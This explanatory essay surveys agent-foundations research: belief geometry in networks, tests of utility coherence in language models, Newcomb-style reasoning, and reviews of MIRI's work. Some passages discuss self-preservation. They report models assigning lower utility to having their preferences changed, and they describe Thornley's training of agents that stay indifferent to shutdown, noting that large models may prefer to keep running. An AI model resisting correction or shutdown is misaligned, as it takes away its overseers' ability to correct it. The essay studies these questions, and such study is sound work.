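Nobody can calculate the correct beliefs for ordinary English, because nobody knows its hidden states. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, got around this by adding a hidden state to English-like text. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea nudged its activity in one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and with each new word fragment the active direction had a 5% chance of moving to a neighbour. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text alone.

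The correct beliefs could be read from this network moderately well, with an R² of 0.49. Guesses at the active direction based on this reading were right 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer. But a control network, trained on text in which the direction jumped to any of the other seven, had an R² of 0.41, so most of the result comes from recognising each direction and only a little from representing their arrangement on the ring. Jerpelea separated the two networks better with a different test, which averaged each network's activity for each direction and compared the averages with all 2,520 ways of arranging eight items on a ring. The true arrangement was the best fit for the first network but did not stand out for the control.

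There is little evidence from models trained on real text. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose activity fills a triangle or pyramid, as beliefs would. In 5 of 13 candidate groups, the position inside the shape predicted the model's next word better than any single feature did. None of three randomly assembled groups passed this test. Levinson also pushed the model's activity towards particular corners to see whether its text changed as expected. The best group, which seems to track whether a text is in the first, second or third person, scored 0.42, but a random group scored 0.36. That group also passed the prediction test only near the corners, where one state dominates, and not in the middle, which would represent real uncertainty. Levinson calls the findings preliminary. The work received funding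 from Simplex, where Shai works, so it is not a fully independent check.

### Do language models have utility functions?

Belief states concern prediction, and a system can predict well without wanting anything. According to the coherence argument, capable systems will also have consistent preferences. The theorems behind the argument do not prove this, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls such arguments weaker than alignment researchers have often presumed. But researchers can test the claim by measuring how consistent a model's choices are.

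Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to say which they preferred. The researchers repeated each question with the options in both orders, then fitted a model in which every outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

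P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0 and both variances are 1/2, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle of the kind a money pump exploits. For the largest models, fewer than 1% did. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest measured utility more than 60% of the time. They also gave lower utility to futures in which their preferences had reversed, although Mazeika and colleagues note that this does not mean the models actively resist being changed.

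Preference cycles were uncommon in the largest models, which supports describing those models with a utility function. If cycles had stayed common, the description would have been poor, whatever the theorems imply about ideal agents. The result does not support the usual explanation for coherent preferences, that money pumps can exploit agents with cycles, because nobody had been exploiting these models that way. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models' utilities resemble one another, and they suspect that overlapping training text is the reason.

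The test also can't detect the preferential gaps that interest Thornley, because the models had to answer "A" or "B". A model that can't rank two outcomes may therefore look the same as one that is indifferent.

### Two challenges to coherence

Fitting numbers to a fixed list of choices is a fairly easy test. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, made it harder by changing the outcomes. They took 100 of Mazeika's statements and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, with the original in the middle. They had models choose between every version and 30 other statements. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. The table gives the share of seven-step comparisons that passed, with and without reasoning before the answer.

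| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, but the largest model did worse than the middle one, so coherence did not simply grow with scale. The test is strict, since a model that chooses one version 10 times out of 20 and the next, better version 9 times fails the whole comparison. Other language models also judged which versions were better, having written and checked them with some human help. Still, preferential gaps don't explain the failures, because a model that can't rank two statements might choose every version 10 times out of 20, which would pass.

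In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether the remaining inconsistency is just noise. If a model has one ranking and makes random errors, and it usually picks A over B and B over C, it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Seven models broke this rule far more than noise would explain, on tasks from judging jokes to comparing city populations. They still broke it when the wording and the order of the options stayed fixed. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, one model sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

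A mixture of consistent rankings can produce a cycle like this. Suppose a model answers a third of the time from the ranking A, B, C, a third from B, C, A and a third from C, A, B. It then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. Chawla and colleagues found that such mixtures often predicted new choices better than a single ranking. This resembles Wentworth's suggestion that a mind might be a committee, but his committee changes something only when all its members agree, whereas here each answer comes from one member. For the moral dilemmas, one model's choices required only one ranking and another's nearly five, though the method is reliable only up to about four. The researchers claim only that the choices look as if they came from separate rankings, not that such rankings exist inside the network.

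These results don't directly contradict Mazeika's, because Chawla and colleagues used different models and questions, and their rule detects inconsistencies too mild to form a cycle. But the results show that whether a model appears to have a single utility function depends on which choices a researcher collects.

### From preferences to effort

Even a perfectly consistent ranking would not show that a model tries to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. Rohin Shah raised this objection to the last step of the coherence argument, and *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tests it. Zhou and Ackerman first measured the preferences of seven models and correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices they had held back. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would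 fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Other language models compared pairs of entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

| Entry compared | Alternative | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor funds an outcome the model ranks high | Funds one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Prompt urges the model to do its best | No such urging | 76.8% |
| Prompt calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
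| Sponsor funds something harmful | No sponsor | 40.5% |

A favourite outcome made no detectable difference to the quality of the models' writing. The judges did detect an improvement when the models were told to write better. The sponsor also had some effect, since the models wrote worse for a harmful cause. If the models had written better for their favourite outcomes, the measured utilities would have looked much more like goals.

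Other possible explanations are that a model does not believe the sponsor exists, or that it is already doing the best work it can without a direct instruction to try harder. Zhou and Ackerman cite research in which models' donation advice and refusals followed their measured preferences. So these preferences affect some of what models do, but the models did not show one of the clearest signs of having a goal, which is working harder for it.

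### Newcomb's problem for language models

Language models face something like Newcomb's problem whenever they deal with copies of themselves. Suppose two caretaker robots run the same model, share a heating main, and make the same choice 90% of the time. The payoffs are those of the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma: 2 each if both limit their use, 1 each if neither does, and 3 and 0 if only one does. Under evidential decision theory, a robot's expected payoff is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for limiting its use and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 for taking all it wants, so it limits its use. Under causal decision theory, it takes all it wants.

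*A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) presents questions that test how language models reason about these problems. Some questions have an answer that all decision theorists accept, such as what a particular theory recommends. Others ask what the model itself would choose in cases where theorists disagree. Asking both kinds lets researchers distinguish a model that favours evidential decision theory from one that misunderstood the problem.

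The models differed considerably in their attitudes to decision theory, but each model's attitudes were fairly consistent across types of question. This consistency matters because it would make little sense to attribute a decision theory to a model that took one box in Newcomb's problem but reasoned causally in a disguised version of it. Models that did better on the questions with agreed answers tended to favour evidential decision theory.

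This isn't evidence that evidential decision theory is correct. More capable models also differ from weaker ones in their training data and methods, and people who write about Newcomb's problem online may favour one box more than philosophers do. The answers also show only what models say they would do, and Zhou and Ackerman's result suggests that a robot with a real heating main might not do the same. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the questions are now more useful than the scores.

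### Training an agent not to mind when it stops

All these experiments look for properties that training produced by accident. Thornley proposes deliberately training agents to have the gap in preferences that would leave them with no reason to interfere with their off switches. These agents would prefer one course of action to another only if both last equally long. The caretaker robot would prefer a well-heated day to a cold one, but would have no preference between working until noon and working until midnight.

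Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested whether a reward could teach this pattern. Their simple agents moved around small grids collecting coins. Each game ended after a set number of steps unless the agent pressed a button that delayed its shutdown, so the agent could choose between a shorter and a longer game. The researchers wanted the agents to choose the length at random and collect as much as possible in either case.

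Ordinary rewards teach an agent to choose the longer game whenever it offers more coins. The new reward instead counts coins as a share of the most an agent could collect in a game of that length, so a perfect short game earns the same reward as a perfect long one. It also shrinks each time the agent repeats a length within a series of games. In a simplified version, each repetition multiplies the reward by 0.9. Over ten perfect games, an agent that always chooses the same length earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹, or about 6.5. An agent that chooses either length with equal probability each time earns about 8.0 on average. An agent that can't remember earlier games can't alternate between the lengths, so its best option is to choose at random.

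The agents learned to collect coins well and to choose the length at random. If they had settled on one length or neglected the coins, the proposal would have failed in about the easiest possible setting. Random choice could also indicate indifference, but an indifferent agent would switch to the longer game if someone added a coin to it, while an agent with a preferential gap would keep choosing at random. Under the new reward, an extra coin in the longer game also raises the maximum an agent could collect there, so the agent has no reason to switch.

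The experiment did not test whether such agents would give something up to avoid being shut down. They could delay shutdown by pressing the button, and because they chose at random, they pressed it in some games. The claim that they would not give anything up to delay shutdown depends on Thornley's further argument that an agent without a preference between lengths won't sacrifice anything to make one length more likely. An agent in a small grid also learns little beyond what it is rewarded for, while a large model begins this kind of training with habits learned from human text, which may include a preference for continuing to run.

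## Judging whether the theory is useful for alignment

A theorem about agents can be correct, capture the right concept and even describe real neural networks, and still not help anyone build a safer AI system. Thornley's theorems about shutdown led to a training method, but so far researchers have used it only to train simple agents that collect coins. People who fund agent foundations or are deciding whether to work on it have to judge its usefulness long before anyone has used most of it.

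### Five ways a theorem could help

Dovetail's essay *How theory can help AI safety* admits that it is hard to see how papers on category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, would change the code that programmers at OpenAI write. But theory has helped engineers and scientists in less direct ways.

The weakest kind of help a theory can give is a clearer question. In Alex and Elizabeth, a forum dialogue, Altair hopes for a definition of agency that readers accept as soon as they see it, as mathematicians accepted Turing's definition of computation. Asked whether the field is reducing anyone's confusion yet, Altair answers "Oh, no." Altair also warns that people can feel less confused while their beliefs make no sense, so agreement alone is poor evidence. Better evidence would be that people who used to give conflicting answers can now each work out the right one. Altair's "Oh, no" may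 be too modest, since mathematicians used to get the FairBot problem wrong and a reader can now check the answer in six lines.

A theorem can also supply a rule of thumb. Programmers prefer a method whose running time grows as n² to one that grows as n³, and they seldom calculate either time exactly. With 1,000 items, the first takes about a million steps and the second about a billion. Dovetail expects most of its results to be rough guides like this. For example, a theorem might show that some way of training produces corrigible agents with a probability above zero, and researchers could later work out how large it is. We would know the theorem had helped if developers chose a training method because of it and the resulting systems did better on independent safety tests.

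Some theorems are useful because they keep people from attempting the impossible. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, it grows about 33,000-fold (2¹⁵) in 30 days, and measuring today's weather twice as precisely extends the forecast by only two days. Dovetail would like a comparable theorem about how badly things would turn out if an AI maximised a utility function slightly different from human values. Many researchers' fears depend on the answer, and Dovetail says no theorem settles it. Theory can also show that something is possible, as E = mc² did for nuclear energy before anyone understood the nucleus. A developer dropping or adopting a design because of a theorem whose assumptions the design satisfies would be evidence that the theory is useful for alignment.

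Measurements on real systems would help more. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair asks how to tell whether a trained system is, or contains, an optimiser, and whether a powerful optimiser's effects could be confined to a chosen domain. The belief-state experiments show that researchers can use theory to decide what to look for inside a network. To test whether such a measurement improves safety, researchers could secretly plant harmful goals in some networks and check whether the measurement detects goals that ordinary tests miss.

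A theory helps most when people can use it to calculate outcomes directly. Newton used his theory to calculate the paths of projectiles, the tides and the drag on moving bodies. With a theory this good, an AI developer could calculate from the details of a training run that the system will resist shutdown in 2% of cases, and then observe roughly that rate. Dovetail doesn't expect agent foundations to make such calculations possible.

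### Wyeth's tests

Cole Wyeth of AIXI Labs has proposed three tests of whether a theory of intelligence is likely to become useful.

One criterion is robustness, meaning that the arbitrary choices in a model should make little difference. For example, Turing machines can compute the same class of functions whether their tapes use two symbols or twenty. A robust theory should also remain roughly right when its assumptions are only roughly true.

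Wyeth also wants an agent to be able to learn whatever the theory leaves open. Suppose two caretaker robots initially assign probabilities of 10% and 60% to a boiler fault, and a cold radiator is eight times as likely with a fault as without one. If each cold radiator is independent evidence, three cold radiators raise those probabilities to 98% and 99.9%, so the robots' different priors hardly matter.

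The remaining test is whether a design has a version that developers can improve in small steps. Developers train neural networks by slightly adjusting enormous numbers of settings in the direction that reduces the error. A robot that acts only if a proof exists offers no such direction, because a nearly complete proof has the same effect on it as no proof.

Wyeth's example of a useful theory is the Markov decision process, a model in which what happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's action. It is less general than AIXI, and Wyeth thinks it is less elegant, but it has probably been much more useful. Many video games satisfy its assumption exactly, and algorithms based on it often still work when a task breaks the assumption slightly.

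Functional decision theory does badly on these tests. Wyeth considers it correct where it applies, but knows of no practical application of any theory in which the environment can read the agent's policy. Functional decision theory also depends on how closely agents' decisions are connected, which is hard to work out for two different trained networks. Wyeth admits to understanding AIXI better than its rivals and to fearing that the situation is hopeless if these judgements are wrong. Either could bias the judgements.

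Wyeth also suggests that decision theory from five years ago should typically be turning into machine learning papers today. Work on corrigibility met this schedule. Soares and colleagues posed the problem in 2015, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who work in mainstream AI research, had developed the off-switch game by 2016. Functional decision theory dates from 2017 and is behind this schedule.

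### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

The most thorough outside assessment of agent foundations dates from 2016, when Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, was deciding how much to give MIRI. MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months, four of them written up as papers. Most were by newer staff, whose work Open Philanthropy had asked to see. Two advisers from a group of four read each paper. The group consisted of Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, the last two of whom later co-founded Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, its programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours studying whether the agenda mattered for safety, and the staff and advisers then met for a day.

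The reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. One exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on proof software that reasons about its own logic. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They also agreed strongly that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning now looks much more likely to do so within that time than it did in 2016.

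MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because there was too little time for discussion. If that is right, their verdict on the quality of the work is weak evidence. For example, if reviewers dismiss 80% of good work in an unfamiliar field and 90% of poor work, a dismissal should lower the probability that the work is good only from 50% to 47%. But the reviewers singled out one paper for praise, so they weren't dismissing everything.

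A bigger gap was that no outsider reviewed logical induction, which MIRI considered more impressive than its older work. Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, but it was still unpublished and MIRI asked the funder to keep it confidential.

The funder gave MIRI $500,000. It would have recommended $1.5 million a year for two years if it had wanted to help MIRI grow as fast as possible. It gave as much as it did partly because it distrusted its own assessment. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

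A year later, a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation reviewed logical induction very positively, and Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical on balance because of its advisers' opinions, but it now saw a stronger case that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. It gave more money in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. Both times it said that its view of the basic pros and cons had changed little, and a committee set the amount. The 2020 grant was 15 times the first one, so the size of a grant is weak evidence of what a funder thinks of the theorems.

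Open Philanthropy (2025) listed 21 research areas in its call for technical proposals. It set a high bar for some, including "conceptual clarity" about AI risk and "new moonshots" for aligning superintelligence, but not for theory about inductive biases, the kinds of solution that training tends to find. Arb Research lists the organisation, under its new name, among the funders of Kosoy's agenda.

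### Dewey's estimate

Dewey published a more detailed personal assessment in 2017. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories such as AIXI do not satisfactorily describe how an AI system should reason, and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. But he estimated only about a 20% chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would significantly help people build aligned AI, assuming little other alignment research took place. He lowered his estimate to about 10% when he allowed for other research.

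One reason was that Dewey had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design or repair an AI system. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but he thought this made a much weaker case than MIRI's.

Another reason was that few AI researchers supported the work. Dewey knew that such evidence could mislead, because few philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory even though he was fairly sure it was an important advance in philosophy. He gave the AI researchers' opinions more weight because he had discussed the work at length with the funder's advisers and trusted their reasons.

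Dewey also thought a rival approach, training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, had about a 75% chance of being more promising. Developers have since moved partly in this direction by training language models on human text and human feedback. But they also reward models for reaching correct answers, whether or not a person would approve of each step, so the success of these models isn't a clean test of his proposal.

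Dewey still wanted someone to fund the theory at roughly its existing scale, because few others would pay for it. He said he would be most likely to change his mind if researchers showed that this kind of axiomatic work applied to real AI systems.

Nate Soares replied for MIRI that each piece of theory should help with many kinds of failure. He compared early design mistakes to a choice the designers of the C programming language made in the early 1970s about how to mark the end of a piece of text. The choice seemed minor, but it still causes security flaws.

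*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) describes a related objection from Rohin Shah, that too many uncertain steps separate the theory from its use. Suppose a theorem has to yield a design principle, developers have to adopt it, and the trained system has to behave as the principle predicts. If each step has a 50% chance, all three succeed only 12.5% of the time. Soares's reply implies that there are many such chains. With ten independent chains, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.875¹⁰, or about 74%. But the chains may not be independent, since all ten will probably fail if trained systems are nothing like the agents in the theory.

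### Is there a simple theory of intelligence to find?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised this problem in a 2018 forum post criticising what he called "realism about rationality". He contrasted momentum with evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, and this short definition lets us make exact predictions about planets and billiard balls. An animal's fitness depends on its teeth, its parasites, the weather and many other things, and no short formula calculates it from the animal's body. Ngo thought many people in the field treated intelligence like momentum, but he suspected it was more like fitness.

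Rice and Manheim state the disagreement more exactly. They call a theory precise if people can build at least two further levels of reasoning on top of it, as computer engineers do when they reason from transistors to circuits, then to processors, then to programs. An imprecise theory supports at most one level. For example, we can use the theory that a robot wants warm rooms to predict that it will close a vent on a cold day, but the theory is too vague for us to predict what sort of successor the robot would build. Shah expects that MIRI's theories will always be imprecise, and Christiano has suggested that the details of good reasoning may be messy.

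The best evidence for the sceptics is that developers made rapid progress towards capable AI by training larger networks on more data, without a theory of what the networks would learn. If a network's abilities come from millions of learned tricks, a short theory that covers all of them may explain little about any one of them.

The best reply is that a simple theory can still describe a messy system at another level. Wentworth, whom Rice and Manheim quote, wants a theory of agents that is predictive in the way statistical mechanics is. Statistical mechanics adds nothing in principle to the laws of quantum mechanics, but without it physicists could predict little of interest about a gas. Even fitness has such a theory. Suppose carriers of a gene leave 10% more offspring than others, and each offspring inherits its parent's version. The ratio of carriers to others then grows by 10% every generation,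 so a gene that starts in 1% of the population reaches half of it in about 48 generations. A biologist can calculate this without knowing why the gene helps. However, the calculation relies on counting offspring, and nobody has an equally good way to measure goals.

Agent foundations doesn't depend entirely on the outcome of this dispute, because even an imprecise theory could make people less confused about reasoning and agency. In another passage that Rice and Manheim quote, Demski doubts that there is "a true rationality out there in the world". Demski still works on these problems because AI safety looks fairly hopeless while people remain this confused.

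The dispute matters more to anyone who wants to specify or predict an AI system mathematically. Rice and Manheim distinguish two levels of theory. The first is good enough to build at least one agent that people understand, and the second roughly predicts any agent, including an opaque neural network. Demski expects that people will eventually be able to build an agent from the ground up. This would help with alignment only if somebody used the theory to build advanced AI, and companies currently train neural networks instead. Wentworth wants to predict arbitrary agents, which would help with trained networks but requires a much more powerful theory.

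Ngo has also looked for a theory. His *Towards a Scale-Free Theory of Intelligent Agency*, listed in Arb Research's review of 2025, is about a project that covers individual AI systems, institutions and the drives within a single mind.

### Why MIRI changed course

MIRI announced in January 2024 that it would put policy work and public communication ahead of technical research. Its leaders thought it very unlikely that alignment research would progress fast enough to prevent a catastrophe. Yudkowsky had already said that too little time remained for agent foundations to have a significant effect.

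This complaint differs from Dewey's. Suppose a useful theory is 20 years away and dangerous AI is 10 years away. The theory will come too late unless governments delay AI by 10 years or AI systems halve the time the research takes. Neither would help if the theory described the wrong kind of system. MIRI's stated reason was about time, so its decision is evidence about its leaders' forecasts but very little evidence against the mathematics. By that reasoning, the theory would become more valuable if MIRI's new campaign to slow AI development succeeded.

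In 2016, the advisers doubted both that the theory would arrive in time and that it would fit deep learning. AI assistance with proofs might help the theory arrive in time, but it doesn't make the theory fit deep learning any better.

### The case for carrying on

Defenders have answered the argument about time in several ways. One wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023 that forecasts are uncertain, and that anyone planning for only a few years is assuming that policy will fail to slow AI development. They also argued that success with the first human-level systems would not solve the problem of much more capable ones. Supervision and regulation might work for a decade or two, which would give theorists time. Finally, not everyone who does this mathematics is equally suited to experiments on language models, so closing the field would not produce the same number of good experimenters.

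These are good reasons to keep a small field going even if its chance of success is modest, but they don't show that the chance is any higher. The defender also claims that many machine learning safety projects study problems that theorists identified years earlier, which is better evidence that the theory is useful. Corrigibility is an example, though machine learning researchers needed the statement of the problem more than any theorem about it.

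The defender also described this research as among the least likely to make AI more capable. One reader was less sure and had kept several ideas private for over a year because they seemed relevant to building stronger systems. Rice and Manheim report that Wei Dai, an early contributor to the field's decision theory, gave this danger as a reason for no longer working on it.

Few people have continued this work. Arb Research's review names eight people under "agent foundations" but doesn't estimate how many work on it. Its estimates for five related entries (tiling agents, natural abstractions, Kosoy's agenda, ARC's explanations of networks, and theories of how powerful agents behave) total between 7 and 43 people, though the review lists some names more than once. By comparison, it estimates that 50 to 100 people work on sparse coding, which is only one method for interpreting networks.

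### Shah's advice to theorists

In March 2026, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind told theorists how to make their work more useful to people who run experiments. His team had left agent foundations out of its 2025 safety plan. According to *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), the organisers' summary, Shah said many theoretical proposals have little connection to how companies train and deploy models. He thought theory had the most impact when it addressed topics practitioners care about, made testable predictions, offered concrete solutions, and took account of computing costs and the difficulty of implementation.

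The work by Richens and colleagues on world models provides some evidence that the theory is useful for alignment, because they tested a prediction of their theorem. But nobody knows how many resources their method would need on a large language model.

Shah's advice suits a theory ready for use better than one that still lacks definitions. In 1936, for example, a practitioner would have had little reason to care about Turing's machines. A theorist can reasonably reply that a definition has to come before any estimate of the resources needed to use the theory, but that reply gets weaker each year that the definition leads to nothing testable.

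### A checklist, tried on logical induction

These assessments suggest seven questions to ask about a new paper. The table gives the answers for logical induction, the method of pricing unproved statements so that no efficient trader can exploit the market.

| Question | Logical induction |
|---|---|
| Does it settle something that confused people before? | Largely. It makes sense of uncertainty about mathematical facts. |
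| Has a qualified outsider examined it? | Yes. Open Philanthropy's reviewer was very positive, and a specialist conference accepted a short version. |
| Do its conclusions survive changes to arbitrary choices? | In the long run, yes. Any market that meets the definition has the main properties, whichever algorithm sets its prices. |
| Does any real AI system satisfy its assumptions? | Nobody has shown that one does, and the known algorithm is too slow to use. |
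| Could an observation show that it doesn't apply to a system? | No finite record of prices could, because the definition concerns only the long run. |
| Has anyone outside the theory done something differently because of it? | There is no clear case. Appel and Kosoy borrowed the idea of a prediction market, but for another theoretical algorithm. |
| Could it make AI more capable without making it safer? | Probably not in its present form, since it is so slow. |

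Different answers matter for different papers, so adding them up wouldn't give a useful score. A paper that removes a confusion that was blocking other work can be worth funding for its answer to the first question alone. But a paper that claims to make AI systems safer needs good answers to the questions about real systems, possible tests and changed decisions.

Logical induction does well as mathematics and as philosophy, but poorly on all three of those practical questions. The most helpful advance would be a proof that some practical algorithm comes close to logical induction's guarantees after a known number of steps. Researchers could then test whether a trained model's confidence in unproved statements behaves the same way. Consistent with this assessment, Open Philanthropy in 2017 treated the result as good evidence about the people who produced it and gave them more money, but remained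 sceptical that their research would make AI safer.
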